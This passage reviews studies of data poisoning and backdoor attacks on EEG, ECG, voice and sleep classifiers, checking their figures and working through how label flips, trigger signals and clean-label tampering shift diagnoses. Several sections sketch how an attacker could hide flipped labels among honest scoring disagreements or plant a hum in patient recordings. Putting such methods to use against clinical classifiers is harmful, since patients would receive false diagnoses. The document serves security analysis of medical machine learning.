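None of these tasks involves diagnosing disease. The paper calls the resting recordings ECGs but describes them as 72-channel EEGs. The heart data combine an ECG with a heart sound recording and are labeled "normal" or "anomaly", but all 24 people were healthy.

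The heart data allow a rough estimate of the missing flip rate. The clean classifier separated the two classes almost perfectly, so random flips should have done little damage to its diagnoses until about half of the labels were false. Flips in only one direction would have needed to cover more than half of one class to do serious damage. The attack may also have changed the validation labels. If half of those were flipped, even an undamaged classifier would score about 50%, by the formula for wrong test labels. In either case, the 49.6% score probably means that the attacker falsified a very large share of the labels.

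The 30.5% accuracy under targeted poisoning has several possible explanations. If an attacker flips labels in only one direction, the worst likely result is a classifier that always gives the same answer, and its accuracy then equals that class's share of the data. Such a classifier would score 30.5% if the favoured class made up 30.5% of the data. The score could also mean that the classifier misjudged both classes, or that some validation labels were false. The paper does not give the class sizes needed to tell these explanations apart.

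Perturbation lowered performance by 38 points on the heart data but only 5 on the stress data and about 1 on the resting recordings. The paper doesn't state the size of the perturbations, so the changes to the heart data may have been larger. The attack may also have been evasion rather than poisoning, since the paper describes it as both.

The pair then tried to find the tampered data with a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around normal examples and flags anything outside it. A second version measured similarity between examples with a six-qubit quantum circuit. The table gives detection accuracy in percent.

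| Data | Attack | Ordinary detector | Quantum detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting recordings | Labels flipped | 67.7 | 75.0 |
| Resting recordings | Signals perturbed | 60.5 | 55.2 |
| Heart signals and sounds | Labels flipped | 75.0 | 75.2 |
| Heart signals and sounds | Targeted poisoning | 50.4 | 66.7 |
| Heart signals and sounds | Signals perturbed | 69.0 | 60.1 |
| Stress | Labels flipped | 80.8 | 95.1 |
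| Stress | Targeted poisoning | 65.2 | 50.0 |
| Stress | Signals perturbed | 59.0 | 46.0 |

Onim and Thapliyal conclude that the quantum detector did slightly better against perturbation, but it did worse on all three datasets in their own figures. Its clearest success was with flipped stress labels.

Detection accuracy is also hard to interpret without the poisoning rate. If an attacker had altered a quarter of the examples, a detector that flagged nothing would score 75%. A hospital would need to know what share of the tampered examples the detector found and how many clean ones it flagged by mistake. The ordinary detector's accuracy on flipped stress labels, 80.75%, is also the clean classifier's accuracy on the same data, so one figure may be a copying error.

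### Pulses as a trigger in EEG

A backdoor leaves ordinary diagnoses alone. In a linear classifier, adding a trigger k to a recording x changes the score as follows:

w·(x + k) + b = (w·x + b) + w·k

In a linear classifier with weights w, adding a trigger k to any recording shifts the score towards the attacker's chosen class by the same amount, w·k. The backdoor works if this shift is larger than the correct class's lead over the chosen class. The backdoor stays hidden if ordinary recordings contain little that resembles the trigger, because training can then give the trigger a large weight without disturbing other predictions. Neural networks can learn more complicated rules, but the same two conditions broadly apply. Triggers in voice recordings also rely on these conditions.

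*EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used a train of brief pulses that resembles common electrical interference as the hidden trigger. The classifiers were for brain-computer interfaces, which let a person operate a device through brain signals, and not for diagnosis. Their three tasks were to detect a person's reaction to a computer's mistake, identify which movement the person was imagining, and determine whether a flashed picture was the one the person was looking for.

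The researchers took recordings from one volunteer, added the trigger pulses and labelled all of them with the target class. These recordings made up about 9% of the training set. Each test used recordings from a person who had contributed nothing to training, so the results do not depend on recognising individuals. The team also tested a classifier trained on clean data on recordings with the trigger, because a strong disturbance might cause errors without any poisoning.

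The later study of channel mixing used the same kind of control. Its trigger was the mixture itself, and the attacker altered 5% of the training recordings. The table shows the results for EEGNet, a small neural network designed for EEG, with the stronger pulse trigger. All figures are percentages, measured on people outside the training set.

| Trigger | Task | Accuracy without trigger, clean model | Accuracy without trigger, poisoned model | Attack success, clean model | Attack success, poisoned model |
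|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulses | Reaction to mistakes | 64.8 | 65.3 | 8.9 | 90.8 |
| Pulses | Imagined movement | 62.9 | 62.1 | 5.0 | 86.6 |
| Pulses | Picture recognition | 66.8 | 66.5 | 0.7 | 98.4 |
| Channel mixing | Reaction to mistakes | 66.0 | 65.1 | 20.7 | 92.0 |
| Channel mixing | Imagined movement | 47.9 | 47.3 | 10.5 | 93.6 |
| Channel mixing | Picture recognition | 63.0 | 60.5 | 4.6 | 98.4 |

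The two studies used different movement tasks. The one for channel mixing had four classes, so guessing would score 25%.

A developer who checked only accuracy on ordinary recordings would have little reason to suspect most of these models. The faintest pulse trigger on the picture task was an exception. EEGNet's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 56.3%, and the attack succeeded only 5.8% of the time. The network had apparently not learned to detect the pulses, so the poisoned recordings acted as recordings with false labels and lowered accuracy as label flipping does.

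A traditional classifier for imagined movement seemed more resistant, with an attack success rate of 37.5% for the strongest trigger. But in this two-class task, it classified only 50.1% of ordinary recordings correctly after poisoning and 54.4% before, so the result is little evidence that a working classifier would resist the attack.

Frequency filtering did not remove the pulses. A different routine step could. EEG software often subtracts the average of all channels from each one, and a pulse k that is identical on every channel then disappears:

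(x_c + k) − average(x + k) = x_c − average(x)

Meng and colleagues found that the attack still worked when they put the pulses on only some of the channels, so averaging is not a reliable defence.

The pulses in a test recording also did not have to match those in the training data exactly. This makes the attack more practical, but it also means that faulty equipment might set off the backdoor by accident if the trigger resembles everyday interference. The study did not test this possibility. Unpoisoned data can contain a similar link between equipment and diagnosis, as the sleep recordings from Parma do.

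### Which recordings to poison, and how many

An attacker who can alter only a few recordings can make the attack more effective by choosing which ones to alter. Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Active Poisoning*, using the pulse trigger on four EEG datasets, again from brain-computer interfaces. They poisoned 5% of the training data, changed the labels to the target class and tested on new people. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier had labelled the recording correctly without the trigger, which keeps ordinary errors out of the success rate.

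The most effective methods tended to poison recordings that a clean model classified with high confidence, because a trigger that can override a clear case will probably override a doubtful one. Such recordings may all look alike, so the best methods also chose ones that differed from one another. The table gives averages over the four datasets, in percent.

| Network | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, best selection | Attack success, random selection | Attack success, best selection |
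|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 66.7 | 67.5 | 82.8 | 92.7 |
| DeepCNN | 67.6 | 67.8 | 68.1 | 89.0 |
| ShallowCNN | 66.3 | 65.9 | 27.0 | 62.3 |

Carefully selecting which recordings to poison helped most where random poisoning had been least effective, as with ShallowCNN. This network has only one block of pattern-detecting layers, and the researchers suggest that it has too little capacity to memorise the trigger easily. The advantage of careful selection shrank as the poisoning rate approached 10%. The attacker did not need to know the developer's network, since recordings chosen with one network also worked well against others.

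The attack's success rate varied between people. On the picture task, it was close to 100% for some volunteers and clearly lower for others. A backdoor in a diagnostic classifier might likewise fail on some patients, so a small test could miss it.

The channel-mixing study offers some evidence that the number of poisoned recordings matters, and not only their share. When Meng and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each person on the reaction task, 5% of one person's training data was only about 14 recordings, and the attack on EEGNet succeeded 45.9% of the time. When they trained on 15 people, 5% was about 255 recordings, and the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time. This difference would be expected if the network needs a certain number of examples to learn a trigger. The comparison is imperfect because the single-person classifiers were tested on the person they had learned from.

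Fourteen poisoned recordings, well below the 100 to 500 samples in Abtahi's estimate, were enough for some models. ShallowCNN, trained on the same small datasets, gave the attacker's answer for 81.1% of the recordings with the trigger, compared with 6.8% without poisoning. In the pulse study, too, poisoned recordings equal to 1% of the clean training set, around 58, produced a success rate of about 80% on the picture task. The other two tasks needed 6%, or roughly 100 to 130 recordings, to reach 60%. The number required evidently depends on the task and the trigger, so no single figure applies even to these few EEG datasets.

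One row in the channel-mixing results needs checking because the figures for one task were probably copied from another. After poisoning, a traditional classifier's accuracy and success rate on the reaction task both match those on the picture task to two decimal places.

A newer attack, *Spatialspectral-Backdoor* (2025), reached an average success rate of 97.1% with 85.2% accuracy on clean recordings, also on public data for brain-computer interfaces. Work on diagnosis is harder to find. The pulse study mentions that an attack on awareness tests for patients with disorders of consciousness could cause a misdiagnosis, but it did not try one. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, write that "concerningly little research" exists on the security of such brain technology in general.

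### Poisoned recordings with correct labels

All of these EEG attacks give false labels to recordings with the trigger, which a doctor reviewing the recordings might notice. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only recordings that already belong to the target class, so the review would find no false labels. Someone who tampers with a sensor could do this without touching the hospital's database, because the doctor would supply the correct diagnosis. The attacker would still need some idea of which patients had the target condition.

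A trigger is harder to teach when the poisoned recordings keep their correct labels. If a classifier already recognises a normal ECG, learning that the trigger also means "normal" barely reduces its training loss. A false label produces a large loss, which the classifier can easily reduce by learning the trigger. Clean-label attacks therefore usually add computed perturbations that hide the real signs of the class or make the network represent the recording as similar to another one.

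Results for photographs suggest that attacks that keep the correct labels can be fragile. Schwarzschild's team compared only attacks of this kind, and most failed on networks trained from scratch. The perturbations also tend to consist of fine detail, which a filter may remove.

The best evidence on poisoning with correctly labelled physiological signals is the ECG5000 experiment, where accuracy fell from 94.6% to 7.4%. But that attack was untargeted and altered every recording, so it does not show that a few correctly labelled ECGs could plant a backdoor.

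### Backdoors in ECG classifiers

Research on ECG backdoors has mostly involved tampering with a finished model, which is not data poisoning. It shows what a backdoored ECG classifier could do, but not how many poisoned recordings it would take to create one.

Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, studied an attack on a developer who downloads a trained network and adapts it to new data. The attacker has no access to the original training data but changes some of the network's internal weights so that it classifies abnormal heartbeats with a trigger as normal. They tested two networks on the MIT-BIH database, one that received each heartbeat as a sequence of values and one that received it as a picture. The table gives percentages.

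| Input | Accuracy without trigger | Attack success, original data | Attack success, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 90.8 | 91.3 | 98.4 |
| Picture | 78.2 | 94.7 | 99.8 |

The attack lowered accuracy by 1.5% and 2.8%, respectively, compared with the unpoisoned networks. The picture network was weak even before the attack. Labeling every beat normal would give about 83% accuracy if the test beats had the same mix as the whole database. Ordinary errors may also have raised the attack's success rates, since even an unpoisoned classifier can label many abnormal beats normal.

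The study also tested a defence that compresses and rebuilds each recording before diagnosis, which tends to discard unusual patterns. The defence cut the success rate of a trigger designed without it in mind from 93.3% to 45.4% on ECGs, and to zero on photographs of faces. Wang's team suggests that the natural noise in an ECG helps to hide the trigger. When they designed the trigger to survive rebuilding, it succeeded 93.3% of the time on ECGs despite the defence.

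No ECG study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have planted a backdoor through poisoned training data. The closest is *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which also altered classifiers that had already been trained. Its attacker knows nothing about the training data and retrains the model on artificial signals, half of them with a trigger. The study tested five triggers on four kinds of network and several datasets, including ECG5000 and ECG200, the second of which has only 100 test heartbeats.

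Dong and colleagues report an average success rate of 86.3% for one simple trigger across all their datasets, with a drop of 7.9 points in clean accuracy. The ECG results are weaker, with only four of the 40 combinations of ECG dataset, network and trigger reaching a success rate of at least 90% while losing no more than three points of clean accuracy. In the best of these, clean accuracy on ECG5000 fell from 94.2% to 93.9%, and the network misclassified every heartbeat that contained the trigger.

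The success rate, which is the usual measure of an attack, was 100% in nine of the 40 combinations, but in seven of these the accuracy on clean heartbeats fell to between 36% and 58%. Several networks had exactly the same accuracy under different triggers, 36.0% on ECG200 and 58.4% on ECG5000, which are the shares of one class in the test data. Those networks were almost certainly giving every heartbeat the same diagnosis, so the trigger made no difference, and anyone who tested the classifier would have seen that it was broken.

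## Voice and sleep classifiers

No published experiment appears to have flipped labels or planted a backdoor in a classifier for Parkinson's speech, sleep apnoea or sleep stages. The closest work is two studies by one Italian group, both of which poison the data with ordinary noise. Any other claim about poisoning these classifiers has to be inferred from their features, their datasets and attacks on related tasks.

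### Crowd noise as poison

*Exploring the impact of data poisoning attacks on machine learning model reliability* (Verde, Marulli and Marrone) examined how noise affects algorithms that separate healthy voices from disordered ones. The group extended this work to heart signals a little later in *Sensitivity of Machine Learning Approaches to Fake and Untrusted Data* (Marulli, Marrone and Verde, 2022), which used recordings of the vowel "ah" from 91 healthy people and 91 people with psychogenic dysphonia, a voice disorder linked to psychological stress. It also used ECGs from 14 healthy people and 22 people with REM sleep behaviour disorder, who move and call out while dreaming.

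Marulli and colleagues poisoned voice recordings by adding crowd babble at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels. At that ratio, the noise has more than half the amplitude of the voice, so anyone who played a recording would hear it. Adding noise counts as poisoning only if the noisy recordings are used for training. Adding it to test recordings measures how well a trained classifier works in a noisy place, such as a busy waiting room.

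A more basic problem with the ECG task is that the patients were much older than the healthy people, with an average age of 71 compared with 32 and a standard deviation of about 6 years in each group. A rule that classified everyone over 50 as a patient would make almost no mistakes. Heart rate varies less from beat to beat as people age, and the classifiers used measures of this variation, so they could have detected age instead of the disorder. Any effect of noise on the classifiers would therefore be hard to interpret as an effect on diagnosis. The groups in the voice task also differed in age, by 16 years on average.

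### What voice classifiers measure

Many voice classifiers use a small set of features. The fundamental frequency, heard as pitch, is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. Jitter measures how much the length of a vibration changes from one cycle to the next, and shimmer does the same for its amplitude. If cycle i lasts Tᵢ, a common definition is:

jitter = average of |Tᵢ − Tᵢ₊₁| / average of Tᵢ

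The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the regular part of the sound with the hiss of air escaping through vocal folds that do not close fully.

Voice measures overlap considerably between sick and healthy people. *Towards the identification of Idiopathic Parkinson's Disease from the speech* cites studies that found higher pitch, jitter and shimmer in Parkinson's disease, but notes that researchers disagree about how useful these measures are. Because of the overlap, flipped labels that shift the classifier's cut-off could change many people's diagnoses.

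Adding random noise to a voice waveform makes the measured cycle lengths more irregular, so jitter nearly always rises rather than varying in both directions. Shimmer also rises, and the harmonics-to-noise ratio falls. An attacker who adds noise to every training recording therefore makes everyone in the training set sound sicker, without knowing who is ill.

Suppose jitter behaves like the feature in the earlier example, averaging 0 in healthy people and 2 in sick people, with a best cut-off of 1. If noise raises every training value by 1, the classifier learns a cut-off of 2. This is too high for new patients recorded without the noise, so sensitivity drops from 84% to 50%, while specificity rises to 98%. The same error could occur by accident if a hospital trained its classifier on recordings from a noisy ward and used it in a quiet clinic.

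Spectral coefficients describe how a sound's energy is spread over low and high frequencies. Sacramento, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *The use of vocal biomarkers in the detection of Parkinson’s disease*, computed them in a typical way:

1. Cut the recording into windows of 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds.
2. Measure the energy in 40 frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing separates them.
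3. Take the logarithm of each energy.
4. Condense the 40 numbers to 13 coefficients with a cosine transform.
5. Average each coefficient over the recording.

The logarithm gives an attacker a simple tool. A fixed filter, such as a slight treble boost, multiplies the energy in each band by a constant, and the logarithm turns this multiplication into an addition. Every coefficient in the recording therefore shifts by a nearly constant amount:

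c(filtered voice) ≈ c(voice) + c(filter)

A different microphone has the same effect. Developers can cancel the shift by subtracting each coefficient's average over the recording, unless the classifier uses those averages as features, as the one built by Sacramento's team did. Marulli and colleagues also used the changes in the coefficients over time, which a fixed filter barely affects.

### Eight healthy speakers

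The best-known Parkinson's voice dataset, the *Oxford Parkinson's Disease Detection Dataset* (2008), is small enough for one person's label to matter. It contains voice measurements from 195 recordings. UCI, the public repository that hosts it, lists 31 speakers, 23 of them with Parkinson's disease, while *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* reports 32 speakers, 24 of them with the disease, and six or seven recordings per speaker.

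The healthy class has eight speakers by either count. *Toward Interpretable Voice-Based Parkinson's Disease Screening via Joint Transfer Function–Feature–Classifier–Ensemble Selection* reports 147 recordings labelled "Parkinson's" and 48 labelled "healthy". If every speaker contributed at least six recordings, each healthy speaker contributed exactly six. Relabelling one healthy speaker as sick would then change the labels of 3.1% of all recordings but 12.5% of the healthy class.

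The formula for one-way flips gives the probability of disease at which the classifier begins to diagnose Parkinson's.

| Healthy speakers relabelled | Recordings changed | Share of all recordings | Share of healthy recordings | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 6 | 3.1% | 12.5% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 12 | 6.2% | 25.0% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 18 | 9.2% | 37.5% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 24 | 12.3% | 50.0% | 0.00 |

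After four false labels, the classifier would diagnose Parkinson's in everyone. Relabelling one patient as healthy would move the cut-off only to about 0.52, because the sick class is three times as large as the healthy class. In most medical datasets, the sick are the minority and missed diagnoses are easier to cause than false alarms, but in this dataset false alarms are easier to cause.

The formula assumes the false labels fall at random within the healthy class, but six recordings of one person are much alike, so the damage would probably concentrate on new people with similar voices. With only eight healthy speakers, the relabelled speaker might be the only older man or the only person with a naturally rough voice, leaving the classifier with no correct example of a healthy voice of that type.

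A common way of balancing the classes can strengthen false labels. Sacramento and colleagues duplicated recordings from the smaller class at random until the classes were equal in size. If an attacker relabelled one Parkinson's patient with six recordings as healthy, the dataset would have 141 recordings labelled sick and 54 labelled healthy. After balancing, each healthy recording would appear about 2.6 times on average, so the six falsely labelled recordings would become about 16.

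Published accuracies on this dataset are a poor guide to how much accuracy a classifier could lose to poisoning. *Detecting Parkinson’s disease from sustained phonation and speech signals* lists results between 91.4% and 100% and notes that some of the studies did not state that they had kept speakers in the training and test sets separate. A program that always answered "Parkinson's" would be 75.4% accurate.

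Sacramento and colleagues reported 92.1% for a neural network, averaged over 1,000 random divisions of the data. Repeating the division does not prevent the same speaker from appearing in both the training and test sets. Each division put about 60% of the recordings in the training set, so if a speaker had six recordings and one was in the test set, there was roughly a 99% chance that at least one of the others was in the training set. The UCI table identifies the speaker in every row, so developers can split it by person. Even then, classifying one healthy person differently changes the measured specificity by 12.5 points, and a smaller poisoning effect could go undetected.

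### Learning the room instead of the voice

Voice classifiers may also learn things that have nothing to do with the voice. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) cite an earlier study that detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of one dataset. To find out whether other datasets had the same flaw, they trained classifiers on the parts of clinical recordings in which nobody was speaking.

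They used software to find the silent stretches, joined these together and computed the usual features. No experiment used the same speaker for both training and testing. The table shows three of their datasets. NeuroVoz and MDVR-KCL concern Parkinson's disease, and TORGO concerns dysarthria, which is slurred or weak speech caused by poor muscle control. The score is a weighted F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for each class and is 1 for a perfect classifier. With two classes of similar size, guessing scores about 0.5.

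| Dataset | Features | Full recording | Silence | Silence after noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroVoz | 6,373 acoustic measures | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| NeuroVoz | 88 acoustic measures | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| NeuroVoz | Neural network | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | 6,373 acoustic measures | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| MDVR-KCL | 88 acoustic measures | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| MDVR-KCL | Neural network | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
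| TORGO | 6,373 acoustic measures | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| TORGO | 88 acoustic measures | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| TORGO | Neural network | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

NeuroVoz gives the most convincing result. With both sets of acoustic measures, silence was almost as informative as speech, and removing the background noise brought the score close to chance, although the dataset's creators report recording all 112 participants in the same conditions with the same equipment. The silent stretches may still have contained breathing or faint consonants, which the disease could affect, so some of the information may have come from the participants rather than the room.

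MDVR-KCL shows no such effect in the raw recordings. Its score of 0.87 on cleaned silence is odd, but the dataset has only 37 speakers, about seven of them in the test set. TORGO has 15 speakers, so its scores come from about three people. The TORGO classifier relied mostly on loudness, which depends on the speaker, the distance to the microphone and the recording level.

A fifth dataset, UCLASS, contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma had the classifier identify where each recording was made. It scored 0.89 from silence alone. If patients and healthy volunteers are recorded at different sites, a classifier can therefore separate them by recognising the site instead of the disease.

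An attacker could create such a link deliberately. Suppose someone adds a faint hum to a share h of the patients' training recordings and leaves the healthy recordings and all labels alone. The classifier learns that the hum means disease. Among the recordings without the hum, there are now too few patients, so the classifier also learns that voices without it are less likely to belong to sick people. If a voice has a true probability p of disease, the probability learned without the hum is:

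(1 − h)p / (1 − hp)

This reaches 0.5 when p = 1 / (2 − h). Adding the hum to half of the patients' recordings therefore raises the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.67, as relabelling a quarter of the patients would. In NeuroVoz, an attacker would have to alter the recordings of 27 of the 54 patients. As in other clean-label attacks, a doctor would find no false diagnoses.

The calculation assumes that the classifier makes full use of the hum, and no one appears to have tested this attack on clinical speech. The attack also requires knowing who the patients are. A technician who records them would know, and could produce the hum by leaving a fan running, which could also happen by accident.

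### A crafted attack on speaker verification

The most dramatic figures for voice poisoning come from security research. *SyntheticPop* (Jamdar and Belman, 2025) describes an attack on a system meant to distinguish live speakers from replayed or computer-generated voices. Sounds such as "p" push a burst of air into the microphone, and the system uses a support vector machine to classify these pops as natural or not. The attackers added a steady 90-hertz tone, which the software mistakes for pops, to a fifth of the fake recordings in the training data.

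The paper's summary gives an accuracy of 69% under normal conditions, 37% after label flipping and 14% after the crafted attack. Its tables show that the 69% is not comparable with the other two figures, because it comes from a system trained on all 25,380 recordings, while both attacks used a balanced subset of 5,160. On that subset, the system's accuracy was 37.5% before poisoning, and label flipping lowered it by 0.3 points.

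Jamdar and Belman (2026), in *Pop Goes the Verifier*, report the same small drop and try a less conspicuous attack. They generated speech with a computer and inserted pops of 20 to 50 milliseconds only where a speaker would naturally produce them. The table combines the two papers' results, in percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns of figures, which show the shares of fake voices caught and real voices accepted.

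| Training data | Fake voices caught | Real voices accepted | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recordings, clean | 68.7 | 74.5 | 69.3 | 71.6 |
| Balanced subset, clean | 39.4 | 20.9 | 37.5 | 30.2 |
| Subset, labels flipped | 39.0 | 21.3 | 37.2 | 30.2 |
| Subset, steady tone | 4.1 | 100.0 | 14.0 | 52.1 |
| Subset, generated speech with pops | 18.3 | 89.5 | 25.7 | 53.9 |
| Subset, generated speech without pops | 15.7 | 91.9 | 23.6 | 53.8 |

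The clean system trained on the subset had a balanced accuracy of 30%, much worse than guessing. Chance cannot explain this with more than 71,000 test recordings, and too little training data should have produced a figure near 50%. Either the pattern the system learned was partly reversed in the test recordings, or the experiment contains an error. The result for flipped labels is therefore very weak evidence of how a working classifier would respond to them.

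The crafted attack made the system accept almost every voice as real, raising the share of fake voices it accepted from 61% to 96%. Accuracy fell to 14% because about 90% of the test recordings were fake, but balanced accuracy rose. This is some evidence that altered recordings can change a system's behaviour far more than flipped labels alone. It does not show that poisoning ruined a good classifier, since the system already accepted most fake voices before the attack.

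How the tone caused this is unclear. The 2026 paper states that the attackers also relabelled the altered recordings as real, which the 2025 paper does not mention. Training on these recordings should teach a classifier to accept fakes with the tone, but it does not obviously explain why the classifier would accept fakes without it. The tone may have given the altered recordings feature values so extreme that they shifted the whole decision boundary, since examples far on the wrong side strongly affect where a support vector machine places it.

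The poisoning budget is also uncertain. Jamdar and Belman describe it as 20% of the training data, but a fifth of the 2,580 fake recordings in the subset is 516, which makes a poisoning rate of 10%. They tested no smaller amounts. In the newer attack, generated speech lowered accuracy slightly more without the carefully placed pops than with them. The pops and added noise were meant to make the tampering harder to see in a plot of the recording, but nobody tested whether listeners would notice it.

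A low tone can also mislead voice disorder detectors, although the evidence concerns evasion. In *Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning-Based Voice Disorder Detection Systems*, Perelli, Panzino and colleagues (2024) added tones of 50 to 150 hertz to test recordings of healthy people. The detectors recognised 70% to 90% of these voices as healthy before the change, and fewer than 40% with the loudest tones. The tone's loudness mattered more than its frequency, and detectors that used spectral coefficients resisted it better. The study shows that the features respond strongly to a tone, which is one requirement for a trigger. Because the team did not alter the training data, the study does not show what a detector would learn from poisoned recordings.

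### Minutes of apnoea

Sleep recordings are labelled in much finer detail than voice recordings. In sleep apnoea, a person repeatedly stops breathing or breathes too shallowly during sleep. Experts mark these events, and some datasets convert the marks into one label for each minute, "apnoea" or "normal". Doctors usually express severity as the apnoea–hypopnoea index, the number of events per hour of sleep. Apnoea is mild from an index of 5, moderate from 15 and severe from 30.

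A patient's severity thus depends on how the sum of many small labels compares with a threshold, and an attacker needs to change only enough labels to cross it. In the Apnea-ECG Database, a public collection of 70 overnight ECGs, a recording must have at least 100 minutes labelled "apnoea", among other conditions, to belong to the apnoea group, while recordings with 5 to 99 such minutes are borderline. Removing one "apnoea" label from a recording with exactly 100 would therefore move it from the apnoea group to borderline.

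In an eight-hour recording with 108 minutes of apnoea, relabelling nine of those minutes as normal leaves 99 and moves the patient into the borderline group. The nine minutes are 1.9% of that night's labels and would be about 0.05% of the labels in a training set of 35 such nights. A classifier that learns to diagnose individual minutes would barely change, but one that learns from whole nights would receive a false diagnosis for one patient in 35, or 2.9% of its examples. The poisoning rate for the same nine flips therefore differs by a factor of more than 50, depending on whether the developers count minutes or nights as examples.

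An attacker can also choose minutes whose labels are open to doubt. Apnoea tends to come in runs, and where a run begins or ends is partly a matter of judgement. If the 108 minutes formed 12 runs, 24 of them would be at the edges, more than enough to hide nine flipped labels. A single "normal" minute in the middle of a long run would be more suspicious.

Larger attacks on the minute labels could bias the classifier itself. When the classifier adds up the minutes of apnoea in a night, missed minutes and false alarms largely cancel. If an attacker flips labels only from apnoea to normal, the classifier misses more apnoea and raises fewer false alarms, so the errors accumulate and the total is too low. The table shows an invented example, an eight-hour recording with 120 true minutes of apnoea.

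| | Clean classifier | Poisoned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Apnoea minutes recognised, of 120 | 102 | 84 |
| Normal minutes called apnoea, of 360 | 18 | 11 |
| Total minutes called apnoea | 120 | 95 |
| Accuracy per minute | 92.5% | 90.2% |

The clean classifier makes 36 errors, but its total is still correct. The poisoned classifier makes 11 more errors, and its total falls below 100, which moves the patient into the borderline group. A developer who checked minute-by-minute accuracy would see a drop of 2.3 points and might not realise that some patients had changed group.

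### Flips among honest disagreements

An attacker can also change this diagnosis by relabelling sleep stages, because the index depends on how long the patient slept. Suppose a patient has 112 events in 7.5 hours of sleep, which gives an index of 14.9 and a diagnosis of mild apnoea. If someone relabels ten 30-second segments without events from "asleep" to "awake", the sleeping time falls by five minutes and the index rises to 15.1. The diagnosis becomes moderate apnoea, even though the apnoea labels are unchanged. Relabelling segments from "awake" to "asleep" would lower the index.

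These ten segments are about 1% of the 960 in an eight-hour recording. The two experts who agreed on 78% of segments would disagree on about 211 of the 960. Flipping ten labels would raise the rate of disagreement by at most one percentage point. The rate for a single night would have a standard error of 1.3 points even if each segment were independent of its neighbours, so a second scoring would not reliably reveal the change.

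The attacker could also target N1, the lightest sleep stage, where experts agreed with a kappa of only 0.24. Relabeling N1 as "awake" shortens the recorded sleep time and looks like one of the most common disagreements in sleep scoring. The changed labels would be easier to notice in a laboratory whose scorers agreed as closely as the three experts with a kappa of 0.932.

Label flips that always lengthen or always shorten the scored sleep would produce a visible bias over many nights. But an honest scorer who tends to score drowsiness as waking would produce the same kind of bias.

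## Training shared between hospitals or devices

Hospitals that are not allowed to pool their recordings can still train a classifier together. A false label at one hospital can then affect patients at all of them.

### One round of training

In federated learning, a central server sends the current classifier to every client, which may be a hospital or a wearable device. Each client trains it on local recordings and returns the new parameters. The server averages these, usually giving more weight to clients with more recordings:

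θ_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) θₖ

θₖ stands for the parameters from client k, nₖ for the number of recordings that client holds, and n for the total across all clients. The server sends the average to the clients, and the next round begins.

A malicious client can follow this procedure exactly but train on false labels. Suppose the client holds 20% of the recordings, and training on its false labels lowers one parameter by 1, while every honest client raises that parameter by 1. The average then rises by 0.6 instead of 1. The false labels remain in the client's data, so they affect the average in every round.

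In split federated learning, a small device has to run only the first few layers of the network. Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020), in *SplitFed*, describe a round that works roughly as follows:

1. Each client passes its recordings through the first layers and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to the main server along with the labels.
2. The main server runs the remaining layers, compares the answers with the labels and works out how the network should change.
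3. It tells each client how to adjust the first layers, and updates its own layers with a weighted average over all clients.
4. The clients adjust their layers and send them to a second server, which averages them and returns the result.

Unlike in ordinary federated learning, the server in this split version receives the labels, but it has no recordings to compare them with. It could still count the labels, so a client that gave every heartbeat the same one would stand out. Thapa and colleagues also describe a version in which the client keeps the last layers too, so the labels never leave the client.

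### Five clients, one or two of them malicious

Zahir-Ismail and Shukla tested label flipping in split federated learning with 26,490 heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database. The beats were of five types: normal, left or right bundle branch block (a conduction fault on one side of the heart), and premature beats from the atria or the ventricles. They used a random half of the beats for training and divided it equally among five clients, giving each about 2,649 beats.

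The network had four convolutional layers, which detect patterns in the waveform, and two final layers. Clients ran the first two layers in one version and the first three in the other. Malicious clients changed the labels on their beats by one of three rules. Under the untargeted rule, they gave all their beats the same label. Under the targeted rule, they relabelled one type of beat as another. Under the distance-based rule, they also relabelled one type, but took the new label from whichever beat had the least similar waveform.

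The table gives accuracy in percent. Without an attack, it was 88.87% in the two-layer version and 88.89% in the three-layer version.

| Rule | Two client layers, one malicious client | Two client layers, two malicious | Three client layers, one malicious | Three client layers, two malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 86.99 | 33.87 | 75.00 | 26.50 |
| Targeted | 88.23 | 83.19 | 87.42 | 82.62 |
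| Distance-based | 87.99 | 76.67 | 79.77 | 75.46 |

Zahir-Ismail and Shukla report "accuracy drop" as a percentage of the starting accuracy. A fall from 88.87% to 33.87% is 55 percentage points, which they divide by 88.87 to get 61.89%. Two of their ECG figures do not fit this calculation. They report a drop of 71.31% for the fall to 26.50% and 11.48% for the fall to 76.67%, but the calculation gives 70.19% and 13.73%.

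### Why the second malicious client did so much more harm

Under the untargeted rule, one malicious client puts the same false label on 20% of the beats of every other type, and two put it on 40%. By the formula for one-way flips, the minimum probability at which the classifier still chooses a beat's true type over the false label rises from 0.50 to 0.63 with one malicious client and to 0.83 with two. A beat with a 70% probability of its true type is therefore classified correctly with one malicious client but not with two. A third would raise the minimum above 1, and the classifier would give every beat the false label.

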